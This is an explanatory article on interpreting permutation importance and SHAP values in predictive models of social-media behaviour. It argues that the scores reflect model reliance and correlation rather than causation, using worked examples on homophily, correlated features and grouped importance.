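# Feature importance in models of social behaviour: do the scores show causes or correlates?

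## Predicting social behaviour, and three meanings of "this feature matters"

Researchers who study social platforms often train statistical models to predict whether users will share a link, click on it, reply to a post or pass on a falsehood. The inputs to such a model are its features, which are measured quantities such as a user's follower count or the hour of a post. Once the model predicts reasonably well, the researchers score the features to determine which of them matter. Two common scores are permutation importance, which is the rise in the model's error when an analyst shuffles one feature's values across cases, and SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among all the features. Both are attributions, meaning measures of how much a feature contributes to a model's prediction or accuracy.

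Suppose analysts want to predict whether a user will share a particular link. They know her age, how many links she shared last month, the topic, the time of day and whether one of her friends has already shared the link. The model predicts well on cases it was not trained on, and "a friend shared it" gets the highest importance score. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012) studied almost this situation at Facebook. They note that earlier observational studies had found people were more likely to join blogging groups or bookmark photos when more of their friends had done so.

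A reader can draw three claims from that top score. The reliance claim is that the model's predictions would get worse if someone scrambled this feature. The association claim is that users whose friends have shared a link share it more often than users whose friends have not. The causal claim is that showing a user the friend's post makes her more likely to share the link than if the platform withheld the post.

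Reliance matters mostly to engineers. The people who maintain the model know that its predictions will suffer if the log of friends' shares breaks or a privacy rule removes it. An implausibly high score can also expose a mistake, such as a feature recorded after the outcome. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues recommend the scores for this sort of diagnosis and for explaining a model to the people who must approve it.

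The association claim is enough for forecasting. Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2026), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, rank accounts by their likely future spread of misinformation so that moderators can watch the riskiest ones early. The moderators need the pattern to hold next month, but they don't need to know why it holds.

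Anyone who wants to change behaviour needs the causal claim, for example a designer considering showing fewer friends' posts to slow the spread of falsehoods. Dillon and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with an invented company that predicts which subscribers will renew. Customers who report more bugs renew more often, because heavy users who value the product both encounter bugs and bother to report them. The finance department can safely use that pattern to forecast revenue, but the head of engineering can't conclude from it that adding bugs would increase renewals.

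### The usual data and models

Researchers nearly always start with platform logs of who posted what and when, who reshared it and who replied. They turn these logs into a table with one row per user, per post or per user-post pair. *SMSD* (2026), which presents a method for detecting misinformation spreaders, lists linguistic, user-level, graph-based, behavioural, engagement and platform-specific features in earlier detectors. *Predicting Social Media Engagement using Machine Learning* (2026), which studies posts by brands, uses 53 features for posting history, 63 for visual content, 50 for text and seven for timing. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) forecast how many more reposts a post will collect. They also measure its early spread: how many people it has reached, how central they are in the network,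 how deep and wide the chain of reposts is, and how fast it has grown.

Researchers can read outcomes such as shares, clicks and replies directly from the log, but they have to define "spreads misinformation". Verdolotti and colleagues count a post as low-credibility when it links to a news site that the rating firm NewsGuard scores at 39 or lower out of 100. They exclude replies and quotes, which may not endorse the post they respond to, and posts with no link to a rated site. Their models therefore predict the spread of links to poorly rated sites, which is close to misinformation but not the same.

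Deep neural networks now dominate forecasts of how far a post will spread, according to Zhu and colleagues. Researchers who want to identify which inputs matter often use tree ensembles instead, because these can take a table of named features with little preparation. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the poster has more than 500 followers, and makes the same prediction for every case in a group. A random forest fits many trees to random resamples of the data and combines their predictions. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, as *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026), a study of posts about Taiwan's Bluebird protests, explains.

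A researcher's table of feature scores describes the researcher's model, not the platform's own ranking system. In January 2026, X, formerly Twitter, released code for a recommender that predicts engagement with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the recommender uses no hand-engineered features.

To judge a model, researchers hold back some cases and check its predictions against the actual outcomes. *AraEngage* (2026), on engagement with Arabic news on Facebook, uses 80 per cent of posts for training and the remaining 20 for testing. Posts from the same page can appear in both sets, so the test measures accuracy on new posts from familiar pages more than on posts from new pages. Accurate predictions on held-out cases are good evidence that an association holds in data of the same kind. They are not evidence about the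 effects of an intervention, because nobody intervened in the held-out cases. Those users chose their friends, and saw or missed their friends' posts, in the same way as the users in the training data. *AraEngage* therefore presents its SHAP values as a description of the fitted model and warns against reading them as causal.

### Causes, confounders, mediators and colliders

The causal effect of a feature is how much an outcome would change if someone set the feature to another value from outside. In the sharing case, it is the probability that a user shares the link when her feed carries the friend's post, minus the probability that she shares it when the platform withholds the post. Bakshy and colleagues measured this difference by withholding posts at random, and found a positive effect. The definition includes "from outside" because users who happened to see a friend's post may differ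 in many ways from users who did not, and a plain comparison of the two groups mixes those differences with the effect of the post.

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, which makes them move together. For example, two friends both share a match report because they support the same football club, though neither has seen the other's post. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on the outcome. A friend's share moves a link up the user's feed, and the user reads it and passes it on because of its higher position. A collider is a variable that two others both cause, and holding it fixed makes those two associated. If either a famous author or an outrageous headline can put a post on the trending list, then among trending posts the obscure authors will tend to have the outrageous headlines, even if fame and outrage are unrelated across all posts.

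An analyst who wants to estimate the whole effect of a friend's share should compare users who are alike on the confounders, let the mediators vary and avoid selecting cases by a collider. Training for accuracy doesn't distinguish between these roles, and the model can use any column that improves its predictions. In the subscription example of Dillon and colleagues, sales calls affect renewal partly by increasing a customer's interactions with the company. A model that has both columns splits the credit for this causal chain between them, which doesn't harm the forecast but makes the sales calls look less effective than they are.

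The table doesn't show whether a column is a confounder or a mediator. Researchers have to infer this from the order of events or from how the platform works, and their knowledge is often incomplete. For example, a log of activity on one site doesn't record the e-mail, television programme or conversation at work that led two friends to the same story.

### Homophily and the behaviour of friends

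Homophily is the tendency of similar people to be connected. Because of it, a user's friends tend to have tastes similar to hers, and their behaviour would predict hers even if they never communicated. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) separates homophily from a second source of confounding, the shared environment, which arises because connected people also tend to experience the same outside events. For link sharing, this environment includes the websites and broadcasts that friends follow in common.

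Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? In their example, Ian might jump after his friend Joey because Joey inspired him or infected him with a parasite that suppresses fear. The two may instead have become friends because both like jumping off bridges, or through a thrill-seeking club with a public membership list, or through a fondness for roller coasters that comes from the same hidden appetite for thrills. Or the bridge may be collapsing under both of them. An observer sees two jumps in every case and could tell the difference only if someone restrained Joey, which would tend to keep Ian from jumping under only the first two explanations.

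The proof that follows treats the friendship itself as a collider, meaning a common effect of both friends' traits. Suppose an unrecorded trait, such as a taste for political scandal, affects both whom people befriend and what they share. Joey's past shares then carry information about Joey's taste. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's taste helps predict Ian's, which in turn helps predict what Ian will share next. Joey's past shares therefore predict Ian's future ones whether or not Ian ever sees them. The size of any influence Joey has on Ian is unidentifiable because different causal explanations produce exactly the same records, so collecting more records of the same kind does not help.

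Adjusting for Ian's own past shares does not remove the problem. Adjusting for recorded traits removes it only if those traits capture every part of the hidden taste that affects sharing, or every part that affects friendship. Platform researchers with hundreds of columns may hope they have met this condition, but they cannot confirm it from the data.

One way to look for influence uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared environment should affect both alike. The network researchers Christakis and Fowler used such an asymmetry as evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas responded by building an artificial network with homophily but no influence, and the asymmetry still appeared. It can arise when people named as friends differ systematically in the hidden trait from those who name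 them, and the trait's relation to behaviour also varies over its range.

People who interact often have more chances to influence each other, but they are also more alike and more likely to read the same things. Bakshy and colleagues warn that observational data may therefore overstate the importance of strong ties. A feature such as "a close friend shared it" could score higher than "an acquaintance shared it" simply because close friends are more alike.

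Homophily can also make scores misleading for features that don't describe a person's friends. Shalizi and Thomas describe a toy model in which everyone has a fixed trait, people with the same trait tend to be connected, and each person's initial choice is set by a coin toss. One person at a time then copies a randomly picked neighbour. After enough rounds, the trait predicts the choice although it has no direct effect on it. The association can also change sign within a single run. Age or region might score highly in a model of link sharing for the same reason.

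### Prediction and explanation in social science

The dispute over what a good predictive model can show about causes predates SHAP. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. The larger one, 98 per cent by his estimate, assumes a form for the process behind the data, such as a linear regression, and draws conclusions from the fitted coefficients. The other treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm only by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman, who favoured the algorithmic approach, objected that conclusions drawn from a fitted data model are about the model's mechanism, not nature's.

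He still wanted to learn about nature, however. He shuffled the values of each variable in a random forest and measured how much the errors rose. He presented the resulting importance scores as information about the "underlying data mechanism", and held that this information was more reliable when the forest was more accurate. His own objection applies to these scores too. An importance score primarily describes the forest, and accuracy on cases from the same source does not show that the score identifies causes.

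In a reply printed with Breiman's paper, David Cox observed that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if medical X-rays were cut by a tenth, and that such predictions require some understanding of the underlying process. In another reply, Bradley Efron thought that most statistical surveys ultimately aim to identify causal factors, and asked in what sense the variables at the top of Breiman's ranking were "important".

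In the blog post *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) writes that he once thought one of Breiman's two cultures was descriptive and the other causal. On rereading Breiman, he found that both were descriptive, one interpretable and the other not. Pearl holds that policy questions cannot be answered without experimental data or assumptions that stand in for them. He thinks an uninterpretable algorithm can still do the estimating once researchers have used a causal model to decide what to estimate and how to remove bias.

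*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) gave the distinction its standard working form. Explanatory modelling uses statistical models to test causal explanations, predictive modelling applies a model or algorithm to forecast new observations, and descriptive modelling summarises the data compactly. An explanatory modeller tries to minimise bias so that the fitted function matches the theory. A forecaster also has to limit the error from estimating a complicated function on a finite sample, so a simpler, false model can predict better than one based on the correct causal theory.

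Shmueli also noted that social scientists mostly test causal theories with regressions on observational data, which by themselves find only associations, and justify the causal interpretation with the theory they started from. Studies that rank features by importance usually use observational data too, but without such a theory, so a causal interpretation of their scores has no support.

Prediction had meanwhile been scarce in those fields. Shmueli and Koppius searched 1,072 papers from two leading information-systems journals and found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, seven of which tested those claims properly. According to *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, a short article in *Science*, social scientists have long been biased towards causal stories, often ignoring their predictive accuracy, but computational work is beginning to reverse this.

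Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and colleagues proposed in 2021 to combine explanation and prediction. Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts directs, summarises their scheme as a grid with four cells: describing a situation, estimating the effect of changing it, forecasting outcomes in similar situations, and using causal relationships to predict outcomes not yet seen. Hofman and colleagues call the last integrative modelling and find it rare. A model of link sharing trained on logs forecasts outcomes in similar situations. Showing people fewer posts from friends would change the situation, and the model's accuracy on last month's users does not establish what people would share then.

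## How permutation importance and SHAP values are computed

Permutation importance and SHAP values both describe a model that researchers have already trained, and computing them leaves the model unchanged.

### Permutation importance

Computing permutation importance requires a trained model, held-out cases and a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

1. Measure the model's average error on the held-out cases. This is the baseline.
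2. Shuffle one column of the table, so that each case receives another case's value of that feature. Leave the outcome and the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table, measure the error again and subtract the baseline.
4. Restore the column, repeat with fresh shuffles and average the differences.

For example, a model of link sharing might have a mean squared error of 0.080 on held-out users. After three shuffles of the feature "a friend shared it", the error is 0.095, 0.093 and 0.094. The average is 0.094, so the feature's importance is 0.014. Some researchers instead report the ratio of the two errors, which here is 1.175. On that scale, a feature the model ignores scores 1, and a feature whose shuffling doubles the error scores 2.

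Breiman's original version, from 2001, measured how much shuffling a feature worsened each tree's predictions on cases that tree had not trained on, then combined the results across the forest. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the finished model instead, so their version works for any kind of model. They also remove the randomness of the shuffle by pairing every case with every other case's value of the feature and averaging the error over all the pairs, which takes about 100 million predictions for 10,000 cases. An alternative that needs less computation is to split the sample in half and swap the feature's values between the halves.

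The held-out cases matter because a flexible model partly memorises its training data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a demonstration that pure-noise features can look important when analysts compute the scores on training data. Fisher and colleagues show that analysts can sometimes reuse the training data safely, if the sample is large and the class of models is simple enough.

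Shuffling a feature differs from deleting it and retraining the model. A retrained model can recover some of the lost information from related columns, but shuffling tests a fixed model, which can't adapt. Ewald and colleagues compare the two approaches on daily bike rentals, using a random forest that explains 90 per cent of the variance in test data. Both approaches rank temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six features, but in different orders.

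Shuffling also breaks the feature's links to the other features, which can create impossible cases, such as a day-old account with ten years of posts. The model's errors on these cases still count towards the score. Fisher and colleagues describe a conditional version in which analysts swap values only between cases that match on the other features. This version measures how much the model relies on information that the other features don't contain. Exact matches are rare in a table with many columns, so analysts usually have to approximate them.

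### The score for a correct linear model

A linear model shows what permutation importance measures. Let the outcome be

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε,

where ε is noise that averages zero whatever the values of the features, and suppose the model has learned both coefficients exactly. Before the shuffle, its error on each case is just ε, so its mean squared error is Var(ε). The shuffle replaces X₁ with another case's value, X₁′, and the error becomes

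β₁(X₁ − X₁′) + ε.

Squaring this and averaging gives β₁² times the average of (X₁ − X₁′)², plus Var(ε). The cross term disappears because the noise averages zero. X₁ and X₁′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so their average squared difference is 2Var(X₁). Subtracting the baseline leaves

permutation importance = 2 × β₁² × Var(X₁).

The same result follows from a more general formula that Fisher and colleagues prove for linear models. The factor of 2 arises because the analyst replaces the true value with a random one. Replacing every value with the average would raise the error by only half as much. The 2013 paper *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* extends the result to additive models, in which each feature contributes through its own curve. A feature's importance in these models is twice the variance of its contribution. The paper suggests that there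 is probably no such simple expression for models with interactions.

The score therefore depends on both the feature's coefficient and how much the feature varies in the data. If each friend's share adds 0.5 to a user's expected number of shares, and the number of friends' shares has a variance of 4, the importance is 2 × 0.25 × 4 = 2. On a platform with the same coefficient but a variance of 1, the importance is 0.5. A feature that takes the same value for everyone scores zero whatever its coefficient.

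If the model has learned a coefficient b₁ instead of the correct β₁, and X₁ is unrelated to the other features, the importance becomes 2 × b₁ × β₁ × Var(X₁). If the model has fitted b₁ to pure noise, β₁ is zero, so the expected score on held-out data is also zero. The score is negative when b₁ and β₁ have opposite signs, because scrambling the feature then improves the predictions.

### Shapley values and the sharing example

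SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

The calculation starts from a value function, v(S), which is the model's prediction for a particular case when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in total, the credit for feature j is

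φⱼ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The difference in the last part of the formula is how much the prediction moves when j joins the features already known. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j when someone reveals all the features in random order. The SHAP value is thus the average change in the prediction when feature j is revealed, over all possible orders.

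Take a model that predicts whether a user will share a link, and a user who follows the source and has a friend who shared the link. The model gives her a 0.10 chance of sharing with nothing known, 0.20 if it is known only that she follows the source, 0.30 if it is known only that a friend shared the link, and 0.60 with both known. There are two orders in which to reveal the features:

| Order | Credit to "follows the source" | Credit to "a friend shared it" |
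|---|---|---|
| Follows the source, then friend shared | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
| Friend shared, then follows the source | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The two credits add up to 0.50, the difference between 0.10 and 0.60. On their own, the features raise the prediction by 0.10 and 0.20. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the averaging splits it equally between them. A reader who sees only the credits of 0.20 and 0.30 can't tell that 0.20 of the total came from the combination.

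Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, list four properties of Shapley's rule. Efficiency means the credits add up to the whole gap. Symmetry means two features receive equal credit if they always change the value function by the same amount. Under the null player property, a feature that never changes the value function receives nothing. Linearity means that if two value functions are added together, so are the credits. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four.

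The proof takes the value function as given. It doesn't specify what the prediction should be when a feature is unknown, and different choices can produce quite different SHAP values.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Most models need a number in every column, so an analyst can't leave a feature blank. Instead, she fills it in with values from other cases, runs the model on each completed row and averages the predictions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the main ways of choosing the values.

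Marginal SHAP draws values for the missing features from the whole dataset, while conditional SHAP draws them only from cases that share the known values. For example, if the known feature is that a user follows a news source, marginal SHAP fills in "a friend shared it" from all users, and conditional SHAP fills it in from followers of that source. The marginal and conditional value functions agree in general only when the features are independent. A simpler option is to replace each missing feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero or the average.

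A small case shows how they can disagree. Consider a second model, which ignores whether a user follows the source. It predicts a 0.60 chance of sharing if a friend shared the link and 0.20 if not. Half of all users follow the source, and half have a friend who shared the link. The two features overlap heavily: 90 per cent of followers have such a friend, compared with 10 per cent of non-followers. For a user who follows the source and has a friend who shared the link, the calculation runs as follows:

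| | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with nothing known | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Knowing only that she follows the source | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Knowing only that a friend shared it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Knowing both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Credit to "follows the source" | 0 | 0.08 |
| Credit to "a friend shared it" | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The 0.56 is the average over followers, 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.20. Conditional SHAP assigns a nonzero value to a feature the model never uses, because knowing that feature helps predict the model's output, while marginal SHAP assigns it zero. Both versions satisfy Shapley's four properties, each for its own value function.

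*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) finds the same split across a whole simulated dataset. The paper applies Shapley's rule to the variance of a model's predictions, which gives one score per feature instead of one per prediction. The model is 2X₁ + X₃, and an unused feature, X₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁. All the features have a variance of 1, so X₁ accounts for a variance of 4. X₂ alone explains 0.8² of that, or 2.56, but adds nothing once X₁ is known. X₂'s conditional importance is the average of these two values, 1.28, and X₁'s is the remaining 2.72. The marginal method gives X₁ the full 4 and X₂ zero.

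Marginal SHAP has the same weakness as ordinary shuffling, since it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur. Conditional SHAP stays within realistic combinations, but the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on each other for every set of known features, and errors in those estimates carry over into the scores. Gnasso thinks the two versions measure different quantities and doesn't think either is always preferable.

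According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the first SHAP papers used the conditional definition, but the marginal one has since become dominant, partly because its advocates consider it better suited to causal questions. The most common software now uses the marginal definition. If researchers report "SHAP values" without specifying which version they used, readers cannot tell whether a high score means that the model uses the feature or only that the feature is correlated with one it uses.

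### TreeSHAP

The number of sets in Shapley's formula doubles with every added feature. The study of brand posts described earlier used 173 features, which make about 10⁵² sets. For most models, analysts therefore estimate the values from a random sample of feature orders.

SHAP values can be calculated exactly for tree ensembles. Lundberg and colleagues, who developed SHAP, published an algorithm called TreeSHAP that does this. Whitehouse and colleagues describe it as dynamic programming, which stores partial results and reuses them. A tree has far fewer distinct paths than there are sets of features, and many sets lead to the same leaf. TreeSHAP moves down each tree once and keeps a running tally of how many sets of each size would reach each branch, so it doesn't have to list the sets. Its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, instead of exponentially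 with the number of features. Because of linearity, the SHAP values of a forest or boosted model are the sums or averages of the values for its trees.

TreeSHAP has two ways of handling an unknown feature. The interventional method replaces the unknown feature with values from a background sample of cases supplied by the analyst, which gives marginal SHAP. The path-dependent method needs no background sample. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. Gnasso reports that recent releases use the interventional method by default.

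The path-dependent method can give different SHAP values for two trees that make identical predictions. Suppose one tree represents the second sharing model with a single split on "a friend shared it". When only "follows the source" is given, the algorithm weights the two branches equally, because half of all users fall into each. The prediction stays at 0.40, and following the source gets a SHAP value of zero. Another tree makes the same predictions but splits first on "follows the source" and then on "a friend shared it". In the followers' branch, 90 per cent of training cases had a friend who shared the link, so the prediction rises to 0.56 and following the source gets a value of 0.08. Random forests can produce both kinds of tree, because they usually consider only a random subset of the features at each split.

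### Rankings and beeswarm plots

Each SHAP value applies to one prediction, so to rank features across a dataset, researchers usually average each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases. If they kept the signs, a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others could average out to nearly zero. Whitehouse and colleagues name mean absolute SHAP and mean squared SHAP as the two most common global scores.

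Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP value can give a different order from ranking them by mean squared SHAP value. Suppose a model adds 0.50 to the predicted chance of sharing a post for the 1 per cent of users whom a friend has tagged in it, and 0.04 for the half of users who are online in the morning. In a linear model like this one, a feature's marginal SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the user's value and the average. The SHAP value for tagging is therefore 0.495 for tagged users and −0.005 for everyone else. The mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.010 for tagging and 0.020 for being online in the morning, so the morning feature ranks higher. Tagging ranks higher by mean squared SHAP value, at about 0.0025 against 0.0004.

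Permutation importance would also put tagging first here. In a correct linear model, a feature's mean squared marginal SHAP is β² × Var(X), which is half its permutation importance under squared error. But two papers can still rank the same features differently just because one reports mean absolute SHAP and the other reports permutation importance.

A beeswarm plot, also called a SHAP summary plot, shows the individual SHAP values behind each feature's average. Each feature has its own row, usually with the highest mean absolute SHAP at the top. Each dot is one case. Its horizontal position is the SHAP value, so the feature raised the prediction for dots to the right of zero and lowered it for dots to the left. The row is thicker where many cases have similar SHAP values. A dot's colour shows the feature's own value in that case, typically from blue for low to red for high.

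If the red dots lie to the right and the blue dots to the left, the model predicts more sharing when the feature is high. The tagging feature would appear as a thick clump of blue dots just left of zero and, in a sample of 1,000 users, about ten red dots far to the right. A clump with a long tail like this means that the feature matters a great deal for a few cases. Where red and blue dots overlap, the relationship may be curved, or the feature's contribution may depend on other features.

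For boosted trees that predict a yes-or-no outcome, the software often reports SHAP values in log-odds, so the units on the horizontal axis are worth checking. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of sharing to the chance of not sharing. A SHAP value of 1 in log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.73, but a probability of 0.01 only to about 0.03.

### How the two scores differ

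Permutation importance measures how much accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled, so it requires the true outcomes, whereas SHAP values are computed only from the model's predictions. Ewald and colleagues therefore treat the SHAP summary plot as a description of the prediction function, separate from the methods that measure error.

Permutation importance and SHAP values can differ when a model has learned a false pattern. Suppose a model raises its forecast for users whose names begin with M because of a chance pattern in its training data that is absent among new users. The feature's permutation importance on held-out data will be close to zero, because shuffling the feature barely changes accuracy. Its SHAP values will still be substantial, because the model changes its predictions for those users. The trained model's SHAP values would stay the same even if an analyst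 replaced every outcome in the test set with a random number.

SHAP values also show whether a feature raised or lowered a prediction. A feature that raises the predicted chance of sharing can have the same permutation importance as one that lowers it, because scrambling either increases the error. Researchers who report permutation importance need something else, such as a plot of the average prediction at each value of the feature, to show the direction of the association. Mean absolute SHAP doesn't show direction either, because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

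Some methods, such as SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), combine the two approaches. SAGE applies Shapley's rule to the model's accuracy instead of to a single prediction. Ewald and colleagues explain that a feature's SAGE value is the average improvement in accuracy when it is added to the features already known. SAGE values therefore depend on the true outcomes. Analysts can compute a marginal or a conditional version.

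### Sampling uncertainty

A table of importance scores usually gives one number per feature, but that number would change with another shuffle, test set or training set. Averaging over more shuffles reduces only the variation due to shuffling.

For a fixed model, the uncertainty from the test set is easy to estimate. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) points out that the SHAP values of independent test cases are independent draws from one distribution, so standard statistics apply. If 2,500 test users have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.030 with a standard deviation of 0.050, the standard error is 0.050/√2,500 = 0.001, and a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.028 to 0.032. Cases in platform data are often not independent. Fifty posts by one user carry less information than fifty posts by different users, so the interval will be too narrow unless the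 analyst resamples whole users instead of single posts.

Such an interval applies only to the one trained model. To include the variation from training, researchers can retrain the model on resampled data and compute the scores on held-out cases each time. Ewald and colleagues warn that these models share much of their training data and so resemble each other more than models trained on fresh samples would. Uncorrected intervals are therefore too narrow. The guide also describes a check for scores that arise by chance, in which researchers repeatedly shuffle the outcome, retrain the model and recompute the scores. Real scores should be clearly higher than those from the shuffled outcomes. With many features, some will pass this check by chance. If none of 173 features mattered, testing each one separately at the 5 per cent level would still flag about nine.

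Whitehouse and colleagues estimate SHAP values for the true average outcome among people with given features, rather than for a trained model, which only approximates that average. Averaging a good model's SHAP values gives a biased estimate because of the model's errors, and the bias generally shrinks too slowly as the sample grows for the usual confidence interval to be valid. Their estimator therefore adds one correction for errors in the estimated SHAP values and another, based on the gap between predicted and actual outcomes, for errors in the predictions.

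Computing a confidence interval for mean absolute SHAP takes an extra step because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where the standard theory fails, and many features have SHAP values near zero for some users. Whitehouse and colleagues replace the absolute value with a smooth curve that approximates it more closely as the sample grows. If a feature is irrelevant to everyone, the usual normal approximation also fails. For this case they suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which makes the interval wider than necessary but keeps it valid.

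Their method covers marginal SHAP. Gnasso develops confidence intervals for conditional importance and tests them on simulated data with 500 cases. When the features are independent, the 95 per cent intervals contain the true value in 91 to 96 per cent of simulations. The intervals become unreliable when two features are closely correlated. Coverage falls to 78 per cent for one of the pair at a correlation of 0.6, and to 73 and 68 per cent for the two features at 0.9. More data doesn't fix this problem, which is likely to arise in models of social behaviour because follower counts, past reposts and past likes are often strongly correlated. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends a bootstrap estimate of the variance or a single score for the whole cluster of features.

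Confidence intervals of this kind also don't account for the choice of model. Two analysts with the same data can fit models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues call the set of such models a Rashomon set, after the film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. They propose reporting the lowest and highest permutation importance that a feature has in any model in the set. If the lowest value is large, every accurate model of that type relies on the feature. If the highest value is small, an analyst can drop the feature without losing much accuracy. If the range is wide, a single model's score depends heavily on which accurate model the analyst happened to fit.

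## Scoring features in groups

Researchers who build a table from platform logs usually end up measuring the same habit several times. Posts, reposts and likes per day, and active days per month, are all high for heavy users and low for occasional ones. Measures of network position also overlap, because accounts with many followers tend to reach many people and sit near the centre of the network. Dozens of text features may all track how angry a post is. Users who post at unusual hours often post a lot overall.

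When features are scored individually, a group of them can predict the outcome well even though each one scores low. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify depressive symptoms in adolescents from 154 measurements of their brains, behaviour and circumstances. Emotional stability had the highest individual score. When they scored the measurements in nine groups, five groups scored higher than emotional stability, and life events and trauma scored highest. Most features in that group cover slightly different kinds of life event (chronic or not, controllable or not, good, bad or ambiguous), so they are highly correlated and each one has a low individual score.

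### Two models with nearly the same predictions

Suppose a table contains users' past shares, X₁, and past likes, X₂, each scaled to variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. Model A predicts future sharing as X₁ + X₂, and Model B predicts it as 2X₁. The difference between their predictions has a variance of only 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, while the predictions have variances of 3.8 and 4. With noisy behavioural data, an analyst could easily fit either model.

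Suppose also that each model is correct apart from noise. A single feature's permutation importance is then 2 × weight² × variance, as before. To score the pair, the analyst shuffles both columns together, so each user gets both the shares and the likes of one other user. The pair's importance is twice the variance of its combined contribution, which for Model A is 2 × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 7.6.

| Columns shuffled | Model A, weights (1, 1) | Model B, weights (2, 0) |
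|---|---|---|
| Past shares | 2 | 8 |
| Past likes | 2 | 0 |
| Both together | 7.6 | 8 |

Likes matter as much as shares in Model A and not at all in Model B, but the two models' group scores differ by only about 5 per cent. If the analyst tests both models on the same outcomes, generated with equal weights for likes and shares, Model B scores 7.6 for shares, 0 for likes and 7.6 for the group, and the two models have the same group score.

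Model A's single scores add up to 4, which is 3.6 less than the group score of 7.6. The difference comes from the covariance between the features. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, derive the same relation for SHAP. If a feature's importance is the variance of its SHAP values, a pair's importance is the sum of the two features' importances plus twice the covariance of their SHAP values. In their model of stroke patients' recovery, ten correlated scores for daily living took up many places in the ranking. Combined into one feature, they ranked second, about level with the severity of the stroke.

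The covariance can also lower a group's score. With weights of (1, −1), each feature still scores 2, but the pair scores 0.4, because the two contributions nearly cancel for most users. Bosschieter and colleagues found this pattern in simulations, where two correlated features with opposing effects had lower importance together than either had alone.

Marginal SHAP values swing in the same way. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, study models with weights (1 + α, 1 − α) on two nearly identical features. Setting α = 0 gives Model A, and α = 1 gives Model B. The marginal values change with the weights, while conditional SHAP values hardly change. Suppose the features are normally distributed and a user is one standard deviation above average on both shares and likes.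 Her marginal values are 1 and 1 under Model A but 2 and 0 under Model B. Her conditional values are 1 and 1 under Model A and 1.1 and 0.9 under Model B. The two values add up to 2 in every case.

### Methods for scoring a group

Joint permutation, the method in the example above, preserves the relationships among the features in the group. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) also defines the reverse method, in which the analyst shuffles every column outside the group and measures how much accuracy remains.

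Refitting means retraining the model without the group and measuring how much the error rises. Analysts can also train a model on the group alone and compare its error with that of guessing the average. If Model A is correct, dropping likes and retraining raises the mean squared error by only 0.19, because past shares account for 81 per cent of the variance in likes. Dropping shares instead also raises it by 0.19, but dropping both raises it by 3.8. In a linear model, a feature's refitting score is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features can't predict (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023, *Feature Importance*). A feature with an exact copy in the table therefore scores zero, however large its coefficient.

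Group Shapley applies Shapley's formula to whole families of features instead of single features. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) propose it in *groupShapley*, partly to save computing time. The study of brand posts described earlier has four families, so the formula would need only 16 sets of families. Au and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's accuracy instead of its predictions.

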